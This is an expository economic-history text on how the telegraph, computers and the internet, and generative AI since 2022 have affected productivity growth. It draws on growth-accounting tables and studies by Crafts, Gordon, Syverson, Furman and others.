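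The telegraph's effects are hard to separate from those of railways and steam power because the technologies spread together. Telegraph companies ran their wires along railway tracks, and Chicago got its first telegraph line and its first railway from the east within about five years of each other. If trade in a town then grew, either could have been responsible. The best evidence comes from the Atlantic, where the cable suddenly made news travel faster while cotton went on crossing at the same speed.

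In many cases the gain depended on both the railway and the telegraph. After refrigerated railway cars arrived in 1874, companies could slaughter cattle in Chicago and send the beef east for half the cost of sending live animals. They used the telegraph to time shipments so that less of the meat would spoil.

Railways also did far more business than the telegraph, so they are a more natural explanation for any increase in growth. Crafts reports that their benefits were small at first and grew as they carried more of the economy's traffic. In the best-known estimate, the economic historian Robert Fogel found that even railway freight saved the United States only a few percent of its national income in 1890.

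The American gains from the telegraph were smaller still. Exports were about 7% of national income, so a saving of 8% on all of them would have been worth about 0.5% of income. Adding 0.4% for savings on railway track and 0.1% for gains to telegraph customers brings the total to 1%. Spread over the fifty years after the first American line, that is 0.02 percentage points of growth a year. The real figure could be twice as high, or zero, without changing the American growth rates in the table by more than a rounding error.

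## Computers and the internet

Robert Solow, the pioneer of growth accounting, wrote in *We'd better watch out*, a book review for the *New York Times*, that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Solow, 1987). Economists call this the *Solow paradox*.

Computers had certainly improved. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimates that calculating became perhaps ten times as efficient in the century before the Second World War. Computer power then grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling about every nineteen months. At that rate it grew thirteenfold about every six years, whereas English book production took a century after the 1450s to become thirteen times as productive. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, puts the total improvement since people calculated by hand at between 1.7 trillion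 and 76 trillion times, depending on the measure.

Over the same period, *labour productivity* (output per hour of work) in American businesses outside farming grew quickly, then slowly, then quickly again for nine years.

| Period | Growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1973 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 1973 to 1995 | 1.5% | 47 |
| 1995 to 2004 | 3.1% | 23 |
| 2004 to 2019 | 1.4% | 50 |
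| 2019 to 2025 | 2.2% | 32 |

The underlying data come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Moss, Nunn and Shambaugh (2020), in *The Slowdown in Productivity Growth and Policies That Can Restore It*, also put growth since 2004 at 1.4%. The last figure comes from the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Estimates for the first period vary. A Federal Reserve table gives 3.2% for 1948 to 1973, which would make the slowdown after 1973 sharper.

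Computers probably did not cause the slowdown that began in 1973, because few firms had their own at the time. The puzzle is why computers did so little to offset it for 22 years, and why growth fell again after 2004, when almost every firm was online.

### A small part of the economy

Triplett (1998) reviewed the usual explanations in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. The simplest is that computers were not really everywhere, because they made up only a small share of GDP and of the country's capital.

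Two economists at the Federal Reserve, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, tested this by giving computers their own entry in the growth accounts. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, sets out their figures. From 1974 to 1990, the stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8% a year, but it earned only about 1% of all income. Its contribution to growth was therefore small:

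$$28.8\% \times 0.01 \approx 0.29 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

Software and communications equipment together added another 0.23 points. Rising productivity in the factories that made computers and chips added 0.17, bringing the total to 0.69.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives a revised breakdown of growth in output per hour. All figures are in percentage points a year, and "computing" includes software and communications equipment.

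| Source of growth | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing equipment per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Higher productivity in making it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| More capital of other kinds | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Everything else, including workers' skills | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Total growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Computers accounted for half of the growth in output per hour from 1974 to 1990, the period when Solow could not see them in the productivity statistics. Growth was slow because all other sources together contributed only 0.68 percentage points a year. Before 1973, those sources must have supplied most of the 2.8% annual growth.

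The small share of computers explains why their rapid progress had such a modest effect. It doesn't explain why the rest of the economy slowed down, or why better information didn't help it more. If computers raised the productivity of a firm's workers and other machines by more than the firm had paid for, the extra gain would appear in the fourth row, but that row shows little gain before 1990.

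### Factories built for steam

Economists class steam engines, electricity and computers as *general-purpose technologies*. These technologies spread to most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David argued that they take decades to raise productivity because people have to reorganise their work around them. His example was the electrification of American factories.

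A steam-powered factory usually had one big engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short, and they put each machine where a belt could reach it. The whole system turned even when only one machine was in use.

Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories. Many of the first owners to switch replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. A factory could then be a light building on a single floor, with machines in the order workers needed them and cranes where the shafts had been. Workers could stop one machine for repair without stopping the rest.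 But all this required a new building, and few owners would replace one that was still sound.

Electric motors drove about half of factory machinery by the early 1920s. Crafts reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the following decade. David and Gavin Wright compared industries that had adopted individual motors to different degrees, and their results imply that the motors supplied 2.4 percentage points of that growth. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this added roughly 0.7 percentage points to annual national growth.

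Something similar happened in offices. A firm that puts its order forms on a computer saves some typing. It saves much more work if it also stops requiring six people to approve each order, but then it has to change their jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, firms that bought more computers gained about as much output as the computers cost. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large, which fits the idea that firms slowly reorganised around their machines.

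David published his argument five years before American productivity growth sped up in 1995, so he deserves some credit for predicting it. The length of the delay is harder to test, because almost any date for the surge would have matched the precedent of either electricity or steam. Crafts counts about 40 years from the first power stations to electricity's main effect on growth, and about 80 years from James Watt's steam engine to steam's main effect. The first commercial computers appeared in the early 1950s, a little over 40 years before 1995, but the microprocessor appeared only in 1971.

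### Investment that nobody counts

Reorganising a firm costs money long before it brings any in. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this delay predictably distorts productivity statistics. Suppose ten workers each produce goods worth 100 crowns a month. Their firm installs a new computer system, and for one month two of them stop their usual work to redesign how it handles orders.

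| | Goods sold, crowns | Value of the new system of work, crowns | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Month of redesign | 800 | 200 | 80 |
| Each month afterwards | 1,100 | 0 | 110 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% in the month of redesign, although the two workers have made something valuable, because statisticians count a new machine as output but not a better way of handling orders. Afterwards, measured productivity is 10% higher than before the redesign. Part of that gain is a return on what the two workers did, but statisticians count it all as free technical progress. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

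Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated this hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a firm's computers at much more than the firm paid for them, the difference may reflect new skills and procedures that came with the machines. They calculated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Spread over forty years, that would add just under 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. High share prices can also reflect monopoly profits or too much optimism, so the estimate could easily be too high.

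Hidden investment is a reasonable explanation for part of the weak growth of the 1970s and 1980s, when firms were first learning to use computers. It explains the slowdown after 2004 less well, because hidden investment would have had to speed up just as firms were buying new computing equipment more slowly.

### Making computers and using them

Growth in output per hour was 0.89 percentage points higher in 1996–2001 than in 1991–1995. In their revised accounts, Oliner and Sichel attribute 0.56 points of the increase to greater use of computing equipment and 0.36 points to higher productivity in making that equipment, which together slightly exceed the total.

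Among manufacturers, chip makers brought out better products more quickly, and measured productivity growth in their industry doubled to almost 50% a year. The industry was less than 1% of the economy, but its productivity grew fast enough to noticeably raise the figure for the whole economy.

There is less agreement about how much the users of computers gained. In an early version of the accounts, total factor productivity growth outside the computer industry more than doubled, from 0.51 points a year before 1996 to 1.13 afterwards. This looked like the effect of the reorganisation David had predicted. In the later version, which used revised data and included the recession year of 2001, the increase almost disappeared. These revisions show that Crafts was right to warn in 2001 that it was too soon to interpret the late 1990s.

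The McKinsey Global Institute, in *US Productivity Growth 1995–2000* (2001), divided up the same acceleration by industry. It attributed nearly all of it to six industries, with wholesale and retail trade supplying about half. Securities trading came next, helped by a stock market boom, and the others were telecommunications and the makers of chips and computers. (This is compatible with Oliner and Sichel's accounts, since much of the computing equipment that firms bought went to shops, warehouses and banks.)

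Walmart, the most important retailer, used bar codes and a private satellite network to track each shop's sales, so suppliers could replace goods without holding large stocks. McKinsey found that in 1987 Walmart was already about 40% more productive than its competitors but had only 9% of the general merchandise market. By 1995 it had 27%, and its competitors had begun to copy it. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new, more productive shops replacing old ones.

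European firms could buy the same computers but got less from them. Crafts puts computing's contribution to growth from 1995 to 2000, including the making of the equipment, at 1.29 percentage points a year in the United States, 1.01 in Britain, 0.57 in France and 0.53 in Germany. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American-owned firms in Britain got more output from their computers than other firms there, especially in industries such as retailing, so management seems to have mattered as much as the computers themselves.

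### Why the surge ended

Growth in output per hour fell from 2.9% in 2004 to 1.1% in 2006, so the slowdown began before the financial crisis. Murray (2017), in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, uses a slightly wider definition of business and estimates that growth was 1.9 percentage points lower in 2004–2015 than in 1995–2004.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own growth accounts, "information equipment" covers computers, communications equipment and some instruments, but not software.

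| | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour, per year | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Contribution of information equipment, points | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of total factor productivity, points | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Growth of computer capital, per year | 28.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% |

Computer capital grew only a fifth as fast after 2007 as in the 1990s, and information equipment earned a smaller share of income. Together, these changes directly account for only 0.2 points of the 1.2-point fall in growth after 2007, while slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for 0.7 points.

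Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured the cost of computation, including newer kinds of chip and the computing that firms rent online. They found that the cost kept falling rapidly after the mid-2000s. The decline slowed only from the mid-2010s, a decade too late to explain the drop in productivity growth.

The better explanation for the slowdown after 2004 is that firms had finished the easiest reorganisations. A supermarket chain can replace handwritten stock lists with bar codes only once. After the best chains have displaced the worst, their advantage stops adding to growth, even if computers keep getting faster. John Fernald found that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily, as we would expect if they had just completed a large one-time improvement.

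Electricity is a partial precedent. American output per hour grew by 1.7% a year from 1890 to 1918, 2.7% in the 1920s and 1.8% from 1930 to 1947, according to the Federal Reserve's table. The Depression and the war make the last figure hard to interpret, but electrifying factories did not keep productivity growth at its 1920s rate either.

### Were computers less important than they seemed?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued since the 1990s that computers were less important than earlier inventions. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he describes how electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern chemicals and the telephone changed almost every part of life between 1870 and 1970. People stopped carrying water and coal, travelled much faster and lived decades longer. Computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and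 the handling of information. Most offices had desktop computers, spreadsheets and internet connections by 2004, and in Gordon's view office work has changed fairly little since.

By Gordon's figures, total factor productivity grew by almost 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, by 1.0% during the computer surge of 1994 to 2004, and by 0.4% in the next decade. Gordon and Sayed (2024) call the 2010s the slowest decade for productivity growth in recorded American history, with output per hour in private business growing by 1.1% a year.

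Gordon's argument explains the timing after 2004 well. It also fits the continued fall in the price of computing, because cheaper machines add little once firms have run out of good new uses for them. But he compares computers with a whole group of great inventions. One technology could be as important as electricity and still add less to growth than electricity, engines, plumbing and chemicals did together. Since 2019, output per hour has also grown at twice the rate Gordon and Sayed give for the 2010s, so that decade's slow growth was not permanent.

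### Free services

Another possibility is that growth never slowed and statisticians failed to count part of it. GDP mainly counts what people pay for, and much of what the internet provides is free. When a tourist who once bought a map for ten dollars uses a better one for free on a phone, measured output falls by ten dollars.

Economists made a similar argument about the first slowdown. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* notes that economists have long considered services badly measured. When a bank installs cash machines, for example, its customers can take out money at midnight, but this may add nothing to the bank's measured output. But statisticians had measured services badly before 1973 too, so these errors could explain why growth fell that year only if they became much worse at about that time.

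Syverson examined the second slowdown in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). If growth had not slowed after 2004, American output in 2015 would have been almost $3 trillion higher, or more than $8,000 per person. He gave four reasons to doubt that statisticians had failed to count that much output.

- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and it slowed no more in those where people used or produced more information technology.
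- Even the largest estimate he found of what people gain from the internet, beyond what they pay, came to less than a third of the missing output.
- For the missing output to be real, the industries that make and run digital technology would have to have grown several times as fast as the statistics show.
- If firms had paid workers to make things that they gave away, wages would have risen relative to measured output. National income did exceed measured output after 2004, but the gap had opened earlier and came from high profits.

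The second reason looks weaker now. In experiments reported in 2019, Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up an online service for a year. The median answer for search engines was about $17,500, which is more than Syverson's missing output per person.

Even if that answer is accurate, it does not explain the missing growth. People already had search engines and email in 2004, so only improvements since then could count as growth that GDP missed after that date. GDP has also always left out most of this kind of benefit. Someone in 1950 would have demanded a huge sum to live without antibiotics or electric light, so including such benefits would raise growth in earlier periods too. David Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that measuring computing equipment prices more accurately would, if anything, make the slowdown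 slightly larger, because it would add more to growth before 2004 than after.

Free services have probably made people better off than GDP indicates, but they are a poor explanation for a sudden fall in growth in the mid-2000s.

### Steam was slower

Crafts compared computers with steam power in Britain, including railways, and with electricity in the United States, using the same kind of accounting for each. He concludes from both comparisons that economists had expected too much of computers.

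| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 only | 0.98 |
| Computing, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. In 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent, British steam engines supplied no more power than water wheels and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Early engines burned so much coal that water remained cheaper for many users. Steam contributed most after 1850, once high-pressure engines and railways had spread.

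The comparison is biased somewhat against steam, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. A computer that costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast counts as a large price cut. Crafts estimates that these adjustments raised computing's contribution before 1995 by a little under 0.2 percentage points a year. Without them, computing would still have contributed about 0.5 points a year in 1974–1990, more than steam did in any period and about the same as electricity did over three decades.

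The steam figures also leave out any benefits to other industries beyond what they paid for the power. For an upper limit, Crafts credits steam with all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. That would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year.

Steam's yearly contributions add up to about 21 percentage points over a century and a half, and computing's add up to about 27 over 28 years. The totals are roughly equal after a correction for the price adjustments.

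Even steam never added as much as half a percentage point a year to British productivity growth. A small contribution in the growth accounts is therefore weak evidence that an invention had no part in a growth transition, and better evidence that no single invention produced the transition by itself.

### When fast internet arrives suddenly

National figures cannot separate the internet's effect from that of everything else that changed in the 1990s. As with the Atlantic telegraph, the best evidence comes from places where a cable suddenly improved communication.

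Until the late 2000s, most internet traffic in sub-Saharan Africa went by satellite or through a few inadequate cables, so connections were slow and expensive. New undersea cables then reached one coastal country after another. When a cable reached a country, towns already on the main land network got much faster connections, while towns further from the network did not. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen compared how employment changed in the two groups, using three sets of data from 12 countries.

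Fast internet made people between about 3% and 13% more likely to have a job, depending on the data. Skilled occupations grew most, but people with little education gained too. Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that connected places had taken jobs from other places. That kind of displacement is the main worry with the evidence on printing and European cities. In the countries with suitable data on firms, new businesses opened, exports rose and some existing firms became more productive.

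These are large effects, but such an employment gain can happen only once. Suppose 60% of adults have jobs and fast internet raises this to 63%. If the new workers produce as much as the others, output rises by 5%. If the rise takes five years, growth is about one percentage point a year higher during that time and then returns to its old rate.

Studies of richer countries are harder to interpret. Nina Czernich, Oliver Falck, Tobias Kretschmer and Ludger Woessmann (2011) estimated that each 10-point increase in the percentage of people with broadband added between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in GDP per person. About a fifth of people in rich countries had a subscription by 2007, so these estimates imply that broadband was then adding between 2 and 3 points a year, as much as most rich economies were growing in total. The estimates are probably far too high for a lasting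 effect, but they could be closer to the truth for a few years of rapid adoption.

Broadband reached different parts of Norway at different times because public funding was limited. Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad found that it made skilled workers more productive but tended to replace workers who did routine tasks. Broadband can therefore raise a firm's output while reducing what some employees contribute.

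### What remained after 2004

Growth in output per hour did not stay at 3.1%, so computers and the internet had no permanent growth effect large enough to see. But nine years of growth at 3.1% instead of the earlier 1.5% left American output per hour about 15% higher in 2004 than it would otherwise have been. Americans kept that gain when growth fell back to close to 1.5%, so the surge looks like a level effect.

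Computers also supported growth before and after the surge. In the accounts, computing added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth from 1974 to 1990, but Crafts points out that this is a gross figure. Without computers, firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment, which would also have added to growth.

The social saving, which compares a technology with its next best alternative, avoids this problem. Tamim Bayoumi and Markus Haacker estimated that cheaper information technology benefited Americans by 5.6% of GDP between 1985 and 2001, or about 0.35 percentage points a year. Australians gained almost as much, 5.0%, although Australia made very little of the equipment. Most of the benefit went to buyers, through lower prices.

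Unlike the Atlantic cable, which brought a single gain, computing could add to growth for decades, because manufacturers could make a better computer every year and each one brought another small, one-time increase in the level of output. Growth stayed higher for as long as firms found enough new uses for the machines. By 2024, information equipment was adding only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, though software was adding more than before.

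The effect of computers is therefore best described as a large gain in the level of productivity between 1995 and 2004, on top of a smaller contribution to growth that began earlier and later shrank. Growth might have been even slower without that contribution, unless other inventions had taken its place. Even at the height of the surge, American productivity grew only about as fast as it had in the 1950s and 1960s, when hardly any firms owned a computer.

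## Generative AI in the economy since 2022

Generative AI produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Four years is too short to distinguish a one-time rise in the level of output from a lasting rise in its growth rate. American output per hour has begun to grow faster, but economists disagree about how much AI has contributed.

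### Faster growth with an early start

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%. Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend, though. The first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6% (Newsroom America, 2026, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*). Growth had also reached 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, then dropped to 1.6% and 0.8% in the next two quarters.

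Longer averages are more useful, but they depend on the choice of dates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts at the end of 2019, just before the pandemic. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) starts in mid-2022 because the pandemic distorted earlier figures. For example, when low-paid workers lose their jobs, average output per hour rises even though nobody has become more productive. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (2026), by Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank CSIS, reports the largest increase.

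| | Earlier growth per year | Recent growth per year | Increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1.5% (2007 to 2019) | 2.1% (end of 2019 to mid-2026) | 0.6 |
| Syverson | 1.5% (2010s) | 2.2% (since mid-2022) | 0.7 |
| CSIS | 1.3% (2013 to 2019) | 2.4% (since 2022) | 1.1 |

By the Bureau's figures, output per hour was about 4% higher in mid-2026 than it would have been at the old rate. The computer surge of 1995 to 2004 added about 15%. The recent rate is also no higher than the average since 1947, so the 2010s look more unusual than the years since.

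The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the faster productivity growth. Syverson dates the pickup from a few months before ChatGPT appeared, when firms were still spending little on AI. The dates fit better with the period when Americans began changing jobs and starting businesses more often as the pandemic eased. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude that most of the pickup came before generative AI had spread and that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. AI's contribution could still have grown since then.

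### Workers that firms no longer needed

A warehouse that needs ten people to ship 1,000 parcels a day may keep twelve through a slump to avoid hiring again when trade recovers. When two of them leave, output per worker rises from 83 parcels a day to 100 without any new technology.

CSIS argues that much of the American economy has become more productive by shedding surplus workers. Firms' use of labour grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output grew almost as fast as before. Growth in hours worked later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021. In the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year. If this explanation is right, the productivity gain will stop once firms have no surplus workers left.

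But firms using AI in place of new employees would also hire slowly. To test for this, CSIS used six measures of how exposed each industry was to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude. None of them predicted which industries cut back on labour or which had faster productivity growth. This is good evidence against a large effect by 2024, when the industry productivity figures end, but we can infer little from it about the two years since.

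CSIS also describes hours of work as falling, but they were still rising slowly, by 0.4% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That weakens the comparison with the period after the 2009 recession, although the slower growth in hours still needs an explanation.

A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which adjusts total factor productivity for how hard firms work their staff and machines, is consistent with the case for surplus labour. It rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%. So nearly all of the gain in output per hour came from harder use of existing workers and equipment, or from more equipment, rather than from better technology. One year of data is noisy, but it does not support the idea of an AI boom.

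### Industries that use more AI

If AI were raising productivity, the sectors that use it most should have improved most. Syverson compared each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–2025 with its contribution in 2007–2019. Contributions rose more in sectors where more firms had adopted AI, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

The link between industries' AI use and their productivity acceleration is in doubt largely because of retailing, where productivity sped up a lot although shops use little AI. Without retailing, the link is more than twice as strong. Syverson calls leaving it out living dangerously, since anyone can strengthen a result by dropping the case that does not fit.

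*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City paper by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), also found that productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI. But a small group of industries accounted for most of the national gain, and adoption explained little of it. Even a strong link would not prove that AI caused the faster growth, since growing industries have more money to spend on new software.

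### Data centres and imported chips

AI has had a much clearer effect on investment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, reports that Americans were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and their equipment by late 2026. He used a Federal Reserve model of the economy to estimate how much this spending had raised output.

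The effect is surprisingly small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. When an American firm buys an imported server for 100 crowns, investment rises by 100 and imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP, also rise by 100. In the third quarter of 2026, this kind of investment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumes that foreigners made three quarters of what it bought. The direct addition to GDP was therefore:

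$$1.3\% \times 0.25 \approx 0.3\%$$

The full simulation gives about the same result. Rising share prices made households richer and more willing to spend, and including this effect brings the total to about 0.6%. Meanwhile, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

Building data centres raises total output much more than output per hour, because it takes more hours of work. The growth it adds is therefore not evidence that AI makes people more productive. Furman deliberately leaves out any benefit from using the finished data centres, and describes the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large".

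Interviewed by Feng (2026) for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. That is about an eighth of the 4% gain. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng in July, before the strong third quarter, that he could find no contribution from total factor productivity in 2024 or 2025, and that the contribution had turned negative in 2026.

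AI probably played little part in starting the faster growth and probably accounts for only a small share of it so far. If growth stays fast after firms have shed their surplus workers, the case for AI as the explanation, rather than the business cycle, will be stronger.

### Many users, little profit

About a quarter of American businesses were using AI by late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures. Many of them use it lightly. In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in August 2026, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than before.

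Profit is an imperfect measure of AI's effects because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers. If every law firm can draft contracts in half the time, for example, they may all have to charge less. Most of the gain from cheaper computers went to buyers in the same way. The flat profit figure is therefore a good reason to doubt that firms have found large savings they can keep, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI has saved any work.

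Asking executives directly about productivity gives similar results. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census figures, probably because the questions and the mix of firms differed. Yet more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year.

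Executives may also overestimate what AI has done for them. In a survey described by Fortune (2026), they reported larger productivity gains than researchers could find in measures such as company revenue. The researchers explain the gap by suggesting that the extra output has yet to arrive, as the J-curve would predict. Economists at the San Francisco Fed add that the present could resemble the mid-1990s, when a productivity boom had begun but was not yet visible in the data. That is possible, but the J-curve can explain both weak and strong results, so we cannot use it to determine which kind of technology AI is.

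Averages also combine very different firms, which Furman divides into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, so their measured productivity has fallen. Most have not used it on any scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. If Furman is right, productivity could rise a good deal even if AI models stopped improving, because the other firms could copy the successful ones.

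### From code to customers

Programming is a good place to look for larger effects, since AI can write code and other programs can test it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

This shows that people can produce much more code with AI without an obvious fall in quality, but not that the company's customers got twice as much value. Developers with targets have a reason to split one large change into two small ones, and a change can stay in a program for years without being useful to anyone.

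According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Much of the first loss comes from the other work a release requires. Suppose a team spends 100 hours on each release, 36 of them writing code and 64 deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and preparing it for users. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours instead of 36. The whole release then takes 77 hours, so the team can produce only 30% more releases. If reviewers have more code to read, the gain will be smaller.

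If both changes came from the same projects, the figures also imply that a release now involves about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of that extra work may have improved the programs, and some probably went into experiments that nobody released, which took little effort once AI could write them.

The second loss comes after release, because people have limited time to find and learn new programs. A new calendar app may mostly take users from an older one. More choice still has some value, and downloads do not measure improvements to software that people already use. But a program that nobody uses adds nothing to the economy, however little it cost to make.

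Even a real gain of 30% in software productivity would have a modest effect on national output. Americans spend about 2% of GDP on software, so by Hulten's theorem, producing 30% more software with the same resources would raise total output by about 0.6%. This estimate leaves out any gains to the people who use the software.

### Thirteen times cheaper in a year

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a *benchmark*, a standard test of AI ability, falls about 13-fold a year. The table shows how long earlier technologies took to become that much cheaper.

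| Technology | Time to become 13 times as cheap |
|---|---|
| English books, from the 1450s (relative to wages) | 100 years |
| Handling an American telegram, at the 1868–1888 rate | about 50 years |
| Computing, at the 1940–2001 rate | about 6 years |
| A given AI benchmark score | 1 year |

The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because a benchmark score is not a finished piece of work. A book in 1550 did the same job for its reader as a similar book in 1450, while an AI model that passes a science exam may still be unable to run a laboratory. Firms also tend to buy newer and better models instead of paying less for last year's abilities, so their bills can rise even as the price of any given ability falls sharply. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres during the AI boom has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips enough to increase overall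 inflation.

The table is better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of its effect on economic growth. Computers added the most to growth only after firms were spending heavily on them and had found new uses for them. If a firm spends 0.5% of its budget on AI, a 13-fold fall in price saves it less than 0.5% of that budget unless it does something new with the cheaper service.

### Forecasts for the next ten years

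The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, with tasks in place of industries. About 20% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by pay, were exposed to AI. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, and would cut the total cost of each such task by about 14%. Multiplying the three numbers gives the gain in total factor productivity over the whole decade:

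$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.7\%$$

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other researchers' numbers into the same formula and got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. They also made an estimate from past technological revolutions, which came to 0.8 points a year if AI resembles computers and 1.3 if it resembles electricity.

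Furman's July 2026 forecast is near the top of this range. He expects output per hour to grow by about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%. Syverson calculates what would happen if the pace since mid-2022 continued.

| Forecast or scenario | Extra growth, points a year | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | under 0.07 | Firms profitably use AI for only about 5% of tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel, task method, 2024 | 0.07 to 1.24 | Wider exposure to AI and larger savings |
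| Aghion and Bunel, historical method, 2024 | 0.8 to 1.3 | AI repeats the computer or electricity boom |
| Syverson, 2026 (a scenario) | 0.7 | Growth since mid-2022 continues, whatever its cause |
| Furman, 2026 | about 1 | More firms learn to use AI well |

The figures are only roughly comparable because the first two rows cover total factor productivity, while the last two cover output per hour, which also rises when workers have more equipment.

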